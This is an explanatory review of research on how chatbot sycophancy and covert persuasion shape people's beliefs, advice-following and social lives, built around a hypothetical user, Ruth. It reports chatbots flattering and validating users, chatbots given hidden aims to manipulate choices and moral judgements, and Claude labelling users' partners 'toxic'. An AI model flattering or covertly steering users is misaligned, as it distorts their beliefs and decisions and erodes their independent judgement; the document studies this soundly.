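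The advice did not make people feel any better than a chat about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who did not, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. Those who followed either kind of advice may have been more motivated to change something in their lives.

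Someone can follow a chatbot's advice without the chatbot having changed their mind. If it told Ruth to ring Tom and she had half intended to anyway, she would count as having followed it. Nobody recorded what participants would have done without the advice, and some may have said they followed it because they thought the researchers expected it. However, participants were somewhat more likely to follow advice they had found surprising, which suggests that they were not only following their own plans.

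The study also roughly tests whether sycophancy makes advice more influential. A language model rated how sycophantic the chatbot had been in each conversation, and the overall rating was unrelated to whether people followed the advice. When the researchers later looked at separate kinds of sycophancy, people had followed advice more often after conversations with more flattery or validation-seeking. This may be a chance result of testing several kinds, or flattery may have an effect that the overall rating did not capture. The researchers did not vary sycophancy themselves, so neither result is strong evidence about whether it causes people to follow advice.

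Luettgau and colleagues varied whether the chatbot had personal information about the participant, such as answers to questions about the problem. Having this information raised the share of participants who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers think it made the advice more practical, and they expect a larger effect from chatbots that have accumulated months of conversations. Tailoring may matter more for personal advice than for political persuasion, because good advice has to fit a person's circumstances in a way that a statistic about immigration does not.

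Most participants probably did nothing unwise by listening to the chatbot. A filter checked every message and blocked the 0.09% of the chatbot's messages that were potentially harmful. The experiment therefore shows that people readily follow mostly harmless advice, but not whether they would have noticed bad advice.

### Chatbots with a hidden aim

A chatbot's standing instructions can also give it a hidden objective. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a trial in which 233 people rated their options in various decisions before and after talking to an AI agent. Agents with a hidden objective moved people toward harmful options and away from beneficial ones. Also giving the agents established manipulation strategies did not increase the harm.

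*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model's hidden goal was to change people's minds about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One version had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another had no such instructions and was told not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards with one-sided information instead of talking to an AI.

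The results varied with the subject:

- **Investments:** Both versions strengthened and reversed people's preferences more often than the cards did, and led more people to stake bonus money on their choice.
- **Public policy:** Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but not significantly more willing to donate.
- **Health:** The version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference. The manipulative version reversed more preferences than either, but neither version had a significant effect on what people did.

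The cards were one-sided too, so these comparisons measure only how much a conversation adds to the effect of slanted information. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users. Participants found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

Manipulative tactics often made little difference. In the policy conversations, they appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other, yet both versions changed people's opinions about equally. Opinions tended to change less when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, but they are worrying for someone discussing an absent brother, whom the chatbot might disparage. The researchers did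 not test companionship, and they list it among the settings that others should study.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested judgements of other people's conduct, which are closer to what Ruth discusses. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and another four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency if a person's rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five.

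When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and two weeks later it was 6.81. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and two weeks later it was 4.67. Ratings of the other acts barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

The design makes the size of these effects uncertain. The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate again, because some were partly accidental. The comparison acts would not reveal this drift because they included both high and low ratings, which would drift in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but the result needs repeating with more people and a chatbot that sometimes argues for a more extreme judgement.

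### Rapport first, influence afterwards

Most research on persuasion by chatbots offers little direct evidence about chatbots that people have confided in for months. Participants usually have no history with the chatbot, and they usually discuss politics with it in a single conversation of a few minutes. Ruth has told her chatbot about her family and wants to keep talking to it. That could make her easier to influence than the participants, but she might also have seen it make enough mistakes to be wary.

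To test directly whether rapport with an agreeable chatbot makes people easier to persuade, researchers would have to assign people to weeks of conversation with an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one or none, and then have the chatbot suggest something they did not already believe. A few experiments do part of this. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), participants joined a discussion in which one AI tried to persuade both them and a second AI. Their attitudes changed most when the second AI was persuaded and the discussion followed an icebreaker session. This fits the idea that some rapport helps, but an icebreaker is very different from weeks of confiding. The dataset *Talk2AI* (2026) covers four weeks of conversations, with measures of persuasion after each session. However, people discussed a set topic such as climate change throughout, so it does not separate a period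 of building rapport from a later attempt at influence.

The closest experiment is Akbulut and colleagues' *Tailored to you*, in which 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations with some people, had other people's answers to a long questionnaire, and had no personal information about the rest. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to take its advice as the days passed.

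After the last session, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on choosing plausible ones. Those whose chatbot had remembered personal information about them accepted no more impossible suggestions than those whose chatbot had none. They accepted slightly more plausible ones (effect size 0.17), although this result was exploratory. They felt no closer to the chatbot than the others did, so closeness probably doesn't explain the difference.

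Everyone in the experiment had spent five days with the chatbot before this test, so the test cannot show whether they would have been more sceptical on the first day. Closeness and willingness to take advice both rose, but this does not show that one caused the other. The topic changed daily, and people may have become more willing to take advice because they found the chatbot more competent and useful over time, which would be a sensible reason to listen to it if the advice was good.

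## Why the influence is hard to notice

Ruth may repeat the chatbot's description of Tom as though it were her own observation. To find out whether the chatbot changed her mind, she would have to know what she would have thought without it. Researchers can get closer to an answer by giving some people slanted help and others none, then comparing how much people's opinions changed with how much they think their opinions changed.

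### Agreement can pass for fairness

If a friend tried to talk Ruth out of her opinion, she would notice, because the friend would be disagreeing with her. A reply that agrees with her doesn't stand out in this way, and it can even seem like independent confirmation, since a chatbot has no obvious reason to favor her over Tom.

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the affirming chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it was only echoing their own view. That impression may matter, because approval had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective. But the researchers measured perceived objectivity without varying it, so people may have called the adviser objective because they found its reply convincing, whichever side it took.

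Validation can also look like disagreement. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". If Ruth admitted that she had been too harsh and the chatbot answered that she was only standing up for herself, she might remember it disagreeing with her.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, found that people also ask a chatbot for verdicts more readily than they ask a person. In one experiment, 520 Americans discussed a decision they were unsure about. Some knew they were talking to an AI. Others thought they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote those replies too. Participants asked for a ready-made interpretation, judgement, decision or piece of writing in 20.0% of their messages to the AI and 11.1% of those to the supposed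 human. Some of this gap may come from differences in the replies, because the model had instructions to act like a person when talking to the second group.

### No answer to check against

If a chatbot gives Ruth the wrong opening hours for a restaurant, she finds out when she gets there, but if it wrongly tells her that she owes Tom no apology, she may never find out. Suppose she waits for him to ring and he doesn't. She would expect his silence whether he was selfish or she had hurt him.

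People can miss the effect of bad advice even when a task has right answers. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to fix two programs, each containing four planted errors. Each student used two chatbots, one per program. Both chatbots ran on the same model and received the same information about the student's misconceptions, but one was instructed to support the student's ideas even when they were wrong.

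With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement that fixing every error would have brought. With the sycophantic one, they achieved about 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. When interviewers asked whether the chatbots differed, twelve students said they noticed no difference, five mentioned things like formatting or the depth of the explanations, and only seven described anything related to sycophancy.

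The students had some sense that something had gone wrong. They felt they had improved the program more with the less sycophantic chatbot, and that it had given them more alternative ideas. But many blamed themselves or the task for the difference. One student thought the session with the sycophantic chatbot had gone badly because of their own uninformed questions.

The same student told the interviewers that when a chatbot agreed with them, they took its answers "with a grain of salt". In all, twelve students said that chatbots they used in everyday life gave inconsistent answers to agree with them. Eight of the twelve still did not recognise sycophancy in the experiment, while they were busy with something else.

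These proportions are rough because there were only 24 students. The students were also comparing chatbots across two different programs, so it was reasonable to suspect that the programs explained the difference. Ruth is worse off in one respect, because she has used no other chatbot to compare hers with.

The sycophantic chatbot seemed to have less effect on the beliefs of frequent chatbot users, but they were no more likely to notice this influence. If that result holds in larger samples, habits such as checking answers may protect people even when they don't notice the influence.

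### What a reply leaves out

As described earlier, affirming replies are less likely to consider the other person's point of view, and an omission is harder to spot than a mistake. Ruth could check every sentence of an agreeing reply and find nothing false. To notice that it had left out Tom's possible reasons, she would first have to think of some herself.

The way people phrase their questions makes the influence harder to notice. Cheng, Lam and colleagues distinguish between asking for a single interpretation ("Does this text mean that she is upset?") and asking for several ("What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?"). In two public collections of conversations, they looked at messages in which people tried to understand themselves or others, or to judge whether something was right. More than 90% of these messages asked for a single interpretation. Someone who asks what a text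 message means and gets a plausible interpretation has little reason to wonder which others the chatbot could have offered.

The students in Bo and colleagues' study reported that the sycophantic chatbot gave them fewer alternative ideas, but they could compare it with the other chatbot. One student said it had offered no alternatives because the student had not asked an open question. That explanation may have been partly true, which would make it easy to accept.

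### Writing with a slanted assistant

Some of the best evidence that people overlook a slant comes from experiments with writing assistants, which suggest how to continue a sentence as someone types. In the first large experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad.

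Sentences written with the assistant were about twice as likely to support its side as sentences written without it. In a later survey, 45% of those who had used the assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without help. The shifts in opinion were small, with effect sizes of about 0.2 in both directions.

People were less likely to notice the slant when they agreed with it. Only 10% said the assistant's suggestions were not balanced and reasonable when it shared their opinion, compared with 30% when it opposed their opinion. Even when it opposed them, more than half called it balanced. The researchers asked about people's original opinions afterwards, so they probably put some people in the wrong group. Even so, the result suggests that Ruth would be least likely to notice a slant in her own favour.

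People also judged the assistant's influence on them. About 34% of those who shared its opinion said it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who didn't share it. The rest were not necessarily mistaken. If the assistant changed the survey answers of ten people in a hundred, the other ninety could correctly say that it had not changed their minds. But the assistant affected what people wrote much more than it affected their survey answers, so some of them probably did underestimate its influence.

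*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, with 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing than those of people who wrote alone. A third group read a list of GPT-3.5's arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less.

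About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, yet their opinions also differed from those of people who wrote alone. This comparison is less reliable than the others because people chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who accepted none may have held different opinions to begin with. Still, it suggests that people can't measure an assistant's influence by counting the words they accepted from it.

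The second experiment dealt with that weakness by recording opinions weeks in advance. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used the slanted assistant shifted their opinions toward its side, while those who wrote alone did not. Roughly three-quarters of the people who received AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

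Opinions moved about as far among participants who were told that the assistant was biased, either before or immediately after writing, as among those who received no warning. The researchers had expected the warnings to help. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. People who receive such a warning learn that the suggestions lean one way, but not how far their own opinion has moved, so they would not know how much to correct it.

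Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have just written, infer their opinion from it, or recall the arguments they wrote about more easily. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. In each case, though, people would probably experience the new opinion as their own, because they had put it into words themselves.

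These results apply most directly to Ruth if she asks the chatbot to help her write to Tom. If it suggests "I'm tired of always being let down" and she deletes the sentence, she has still read it and considered whether it is true. The experiments did not cover family quarrels, and they measured opinions only shortly after the writing. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI for help, so that he knows the original idea was his. Doing the same would also give Ruth a record of what she thought before using the chatbot.

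### Influence that people welcome

Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, compared how much people felt influenced with how much they actually were more precisely, using a task unrelated to opinions. In one experiment, 120 people watched moving dots and estimated what percentage went from left to right. They worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One was always right, one gave estimates about 25 points too high on average, and one made errors just as large, but some too high and some too low.

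People gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they could not just copy it. With the biased algorithm, their estimates still rose from an average of 0.6 points too high to 2.7. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Glickman and Sharot compared the two changes on a common scale in two ways, and both times found that the algorithms had equal influence. But people said the accurate one had influenced them more.

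People may notice influence more when they welcome it. They may have remembered learning from the accurate algorithm because they had decided to, but made no such decision when the biased one changed their estimates. This could also explain why people who shared the writing assistant's opinion more often said it had affected their argument, since they accepted more of its suggestions and had no reason to object to its influence.

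The change was also gradual. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm, and their estimates became more biased from one block of trials to the next. The effect was small, and judging dots is very different from judging a brother. But if a chatbot's influence on Ruth builds up in the same way, she may not be able to notice it on any single evening.

### What 52 people thought they were asking for

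People may also misjudge how often they ask a chatbot to decide for them. For the main part of *LLMs as Oracles*, 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters ran their chat histories through an analysis tool and shared the results. The histories contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Before seeing the results, the participants ranked the ways they used the chatbot. A language model then sorted their messages into eight roles. In four of these roles, the user hands a judgement over to the chatbot, and in the other four the user keeps it.

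| What the user wants to do | Hands the judgement over | Keeps it with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Understand someone's behaviour | Asks what it means | Asks for several possible explanations |
| Judge whether something was right | Asks for a verdict | Asks what different people might think |
| Choose what to do | Asks for a decision or a plan | Asks for options |
| Write to someone | Asks for the text | Asks for edits to their own draft |

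Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent role. Guessing at random among eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers. Participants mostly erred in ways that made them look better. Asking for a decision was the most common role in the messages, but participants ranked it fourth. They ranked asking for different perspectives on a judgement second, though it was second to last in the messages.

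Some of this mismatch comes from the method. The language model's labels matched human experts' labels only a little more than 70% of the time, and a person who used two roles about equally could easily name the wrong one. The category is also broad. Asking for a plan for the evening counts as handing over a decision, but few people would wish they had thought harder about it.

The participants' reactions were mixed. In written comments, 35 expressed surprise, and one "kind of felt a little gross" about asking the AI what to do so often. 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said their use was about right, and 4 wanted to use it more. Asked for one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on the chatbot's judgement. The tool may have encouraged this answer by describing the two kinds of use as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", since the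 second sounds more admirable. Only a minority of the 139 people who qualified completed the study, and they may have been unusually curious about their habits.

The share of messages in which people handed over a judgement grew fairly steadily over the period, which may be one reason they failed to notice. Chatbots that take a position, even against the user, also seem to encourage people to hand over judgements more often. Cheng, Lam and colleagues also analysed messages from the three-week experiment described earlier, and found that people handed over a judgement in 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot and 5.5% of messages to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% for the neutral one.

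The study shows that people have a poor idea of what they ask for, but not that the chatbot changed the 52 people's minds. The effect of the answers is much harder to observe. Ruth could ask for a verdict every night and ignore it, or ask only for options and still choose the one the chatbot described most attractively.

### Users who notice the flattery

Many people do notice sycophancy. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana searched the large Reddit forum r/ChatGPT for 73 words related to flattery and agreement. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 and read some of them closely.

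Some users recognised sycophancy by words such as "Beautiful" or "Perfect" at the start of an answer to a routine question. Others tested for it. One gave ChatGPT deliberately bad business ideas, and it supported them all. Some asked a rival chatbot the same question, or reworded the question and saw the answer change.

Some users found ways around chatbots' sycophancy. Some wrote standing instructions asking the chatbot to challenge their reasoning, while others avoided hinting at the answer they hoped for. One user learned to skip the opening compliments. Many switched to another chatbot, and some stopped discussing personal matters with chatbots altogether. But some users said that constant validation had helped them through trauma or isolation. By the researchers' rough word counts, positive and negative feelings about sycophancy were about equally common, each at just under 10% of the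 discussion.

Noshin and colleagues showed that ordinary users can detect sycophancy without training, but they could not tell how many do, because people who have noticed nothing don't write posts about it. They also did not measure whether ChatGPT had changed the opinions of the users who complained.

A user can notice flattery without noticing its effect. Ruth can see the compliments on the screen, but to see their effect she would have to compare what she thinks now with what she would have thought otherwise. Skipping the compliments may not help much, because she would still read the one-sided facts, which did more than flattery to change people's political attitudes in the experiments described earlier.

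Several results suggest that being on guard protects people less than they might expect. The warnings did not help people who wrote with a slanted assistant, and lower trust in AI advice did not protect Cheng and colleagues' participants from the effect of approval. In Bo and colleagues' study, seven students recognised sycophancy but did not say whether it had affected their work.

One of the Reddit users had been sure that a project would succeed, largely because ChatGPT kept saying so. The user saw this influence and lost confidence only after many other people realised that ChatGPT was designed to please its users, and then gave up the project.

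Noticing the influence can still help if it leads a user to do something that changes the reply. A neutral question may produce a more balanced answer even if the user senses no influence. Some of the Reddit users tested ChatGPT by posing as someone else, and Ruth could do the same by describing the quarrel as Tom might. If the chatbot told "Tom" that he was right too, she would know that its agreement meant little, though she still wouldn't know how much of her anger had come from the chatbot.

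## What weeks and months of confiding change

Ruth's quarrel with Tom may be over in a month, but she might still be telling the chatbot about her day most evenings. Her friends could limit its influence, since a friend who hears about the party may well ask how Tom has been. But that works only if Ruth still talks to them, and weeks of easy sympathy from the chatbot could make her less inclined to. An experiment limited to one conversation can't show whether this happens, so researchers have begun to follow people for weeks and, in one study, for about a year.

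### Three weeks with an affirming chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 American adults. In the first, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on and rated how much various kinds of support from either an AI or someone close to them would matter. Emotional support mattered much more when it came from someone close (effect size 0.77), and so did reassurance about their strengths (0.64). They valued practical information about equally from either source.

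In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with a chatbot. They rated the affirming chatbot no higher than the neutral one for information, but higher for emotional support (0.54) and reassurance (0.73), which are the kinds of support that people mainly want from friends and family.

In the third study, 592 people each named someone they would normally go to, talked to one of the two chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the affirming chatbot expected to need slightly more effort than the others did to make that person understand (0.18). The effect was a little larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners. The researchers did not find out whether anyone then avoided the conversation.

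The fourth study lasted three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations, each on a personal topic they picked from a list of 16. All the topics involved doing something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because a chatbot's approval could do the most damage in such cases. The results may therefore overstate the effect of ordinary use, where many questions give a chatbot nothing to approve of.

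| Outcome | Affirming chatbot compared with neutral | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family, not the chatbot, for advice | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.08 |
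| Intellectual humility (accepting that one may be wrong) | No significant difference | 0.01 |

By the end of the study, users of the affirming chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to the people closest to them. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, although they saw other people just as much. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not make them humbler about their own opinions, as feeling understood by another person tends to do.

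These effects are small. If we picked one user of each chatbot at random, the user of the affirming one would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The researchers had also listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not as one of the main predictions the trial was designed to test. The result needs to be confirmed in another trial before anyone relies on it.

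It is also unclear whether the effects build up. The greater willingness to ask the chatbot for advice appeared early and persisted. Of the ratings people gave after each conversation, only the one for feeling understood by the chatbot rose over the three weeks. The chatbot remembered nothing between conversations, so a product that remembers what people told it earlier might have a stronger effect.

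The main results compare the affirming chatbot with the neutral one, so they don't show whether the affirming chatbot left users less satisfied than having no chatbot would have. The neutral chatbot may have improved people's social lives by suggesting how others saw things, in which case users of the affirming one missed that benefit but were no worse off than without a chatbot. The same uncertainty applies to the single-conversation experiments that compared approval with disapproval.

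### Why people enjoyed their friends less

The researchers think the affirming chatbot made other people look worse by comparison. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. Among users of the affirming chatbot, that gap was 0.13 points. Ruth's friends could be as understanding as ever and still seem to her slow to grasp what she means.

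To test this, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. It multiplies how much the chatbot changed the gap by how strongly the gap was related to social satisfaction. The result was 0.079 points, or 41% of the total 0.19-point drop. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.029 to 0.135 points. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not explain the drop on its own, and the researchers conclude that the comparison with other people is what matters.

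This argument has a weakness. The gap is how understood people feel by others minus how understood they feel by the chatbot, and someone who feels understood by friends will probably be happier with their social life whatever the chatbot does. That alone could link a wide gap to high satisfaction. But the affirming chatbot narrowed the gap mainly by raising its own rating, since it had no significant effect on how understood people felt by others. The two multiplied quantities, the chatbot's effect on the gap and the gap's link to satisfaction, may therefore reflect different ratings. If so, the chatbot could have narrowed the gap without affecting satisfaction. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but random assignment supports only its first step, that the chatbot narrowed the gap.

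Another possible explanation is the affirming chatbot's advice. In the separate single-conversation study described earlier, its advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice, and people were more inclined to act on it, though it didn't seem to make them blame those they had quarrelled with. If Ruth followed such advice for three weeks, her evenings with friends might simply go less well.

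### Choosing the affirming chatbot

In the fifth study, 500 people exchanged a few messages with each of the three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C, and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The affirming chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, and many also found it the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was the most objective.

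Nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two chatbots, so the preference for affirmation is far from universal. They also chose after only three exchanges with each chatbot, and first impressions of chatbots can fade.

### Liking fades while attachment grows

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much the chatbot behaved like someone who wanted a relationship. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, claims experiences of its own and shows an interest in the user's life. This behavior is closer to warmth than to agreement, so the trial complements the one by Ibrahim and colleagues.

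The researchers set the strength of this behaviour with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to a language model's internal calculations. Adding the whole pattern made the model strongly relationship-seeking, adding half made it moderately so, and subtracting the pattern made it cold and formal. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

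In the first conversation, people rated the friendly, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the friendly versions and grown to like the cold ones more. The moderately friendly version was the most popular throughout, and the most effusive one put people off. People rated the friendly and cold versions about equally helpful.

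Attachment followed a different course. People felt about six points sadder on average when conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. When the study ended, 44% of all participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot.

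Participants came to feel more understood by the chatbot over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, but less understood over four weeks in Kirk and colleagues'. The trials used different models and different measures, and the British measure also covered feeling connected to the chatbot. Half of the British participants were talking about politics. It is therefore too early to say that people who confide in a chatbot feel increasingly understood by it.

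Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot made no measurable difference to people's emotional health or to their loneliness and social contact. People were in a slightly better mood right after each conversation, but that benefit shrank over the four weeks. Luettgau and colleagues also found no lasting gain in well-being in their shorter study of personal advice.

Participants who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This doesn't show that confiding harmed them, because they were about the same as a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the people who discussed politics were slightly better off. That comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation and four-week studies. Talking about personal matters also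 made people rely on the chatbot more than talking about politics did, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants showed signs of developing dependency, meaning that they liked the chatbot less over time but were sadder to leave it. The researchers sorted everyone into four groups by whether each of these two ratings had gone up or down. The 23% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because around 28% would have landed in this group if the two ratings were unrelated, given that sadness rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%.

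The difference between the chatbots is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For every 11 people who, like Ruth, had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and personal topics, about one more showed it than among people who had neither.

### Heavy users, and a year on a companion app

Two studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in March and April 2025 had already drawn attention to heavy use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

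The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different topics, but participants decided how long to talk. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Most participants were light users; the average was just over five minutes a day and the maximum was about 28.

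*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content, so an average over all users can be reassuring without reflecting the people who confide most. The conversations all used ChatGPT's voice feature, and the pattern may differ for people who type, as Ruth does.

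Much longer studies are rare. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and to disclose more a year later, whatever their original reason for using it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) also describes people who come to rely on AI for emotional support without intending to.

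In the second survey, people who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The associations were weak. The researchers think that time with the chatbot replaced time with people, but they measured current chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so loneliness or low well-being could instead have led people to use the chatbot more. A person who moves to a new city, for example, may see fewer people, feel worse and turn to Character.AI for company. Once the researchers accounted for current use, how heavily people used the app at the start did not directly predict their later well-being. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants had also dropped out, many because they had left the website used to recruit them.

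This result seems to conflict with the three-week trial, in which people saw others just as much. Time with friends may take longer than three weeks to change, or Character.AI may attract people whose social lives are already shrinking. Only an experiment lasting many months could settle this, and it would be hard to run because few people would use or avoid a chatbot for a year at a researcher's request.

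*The impact of encouraging utterances*, a study of conversation partners for older adults, describes a two-week experiment with 296 first-year university students in which talking to a chatbot eased loneliness less than talking to another student did. On this evidence, if Ruth is lonely and has an hour to spare, she would do better to spend it with a person, even one she doesn't know well.

### Beliefs, values and actions in 1.5 million conversations

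In trials, researchers tell people when to talk and roughly what about. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs (reality distortion), make judgements that do not reflect their own values (value judgement distortion) or act against those values (action distortion).

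Each of these could happen to Ruth. The chatbot can't know Tom's motives, so if it told her that he had pulled out to punish her, it could distort her picture of reality. If she asked it whether she was a bad sister and accepted its verdict, its values could replace her own. If it wrote a message cutting Tom off and she sent it unchanged, she might have done something she would never have chosen herself.

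A Claude model rated each conversation's potential for each kind of distortion. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

A severe rating required something extreme, such as confirming a delusion or taking over decisions in many parts of a person's life. Ruth's conversations would probably be mild or moderate. The rates also cover all uses of Claude, including programming, where such problems rarely arise. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 8 to 10% had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

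When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it most often validated what the user already thought and seldom invented facts. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and wrote complete messages for people to send to relatives and love interests. Users usually asked for these judgments and messages, with questions like "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?", and rarely objected to the answers.

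### Why potential is not harm

A conversation with the potential for distortion may do no damage. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to the doctor, who knows more than the patient and controls the prescriptions. Doctors could easily mislead their patients, but most don't. If Ruth let the chatbot write all her messages to Tom and each one said exactly what she meant, the potential would be there but nothing would have gone wrong. The researchers could not see what users valued or what they did after closing the chat.

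They therefore also searched for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or expressed regret. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, and of action distortion in 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600. They found no signs of value judgement distortion, which would be very hard to spot in a single conversation.

The researchers think these figures are probably minimums, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. That is a good reason to expect undercounting, but classifier errors could also inflate the figures. With events this rare, a classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000 would produce a rate of 0.02% even if no action distortion had occurred. The figures are best read as evidence that such cases exist and are uncommon.

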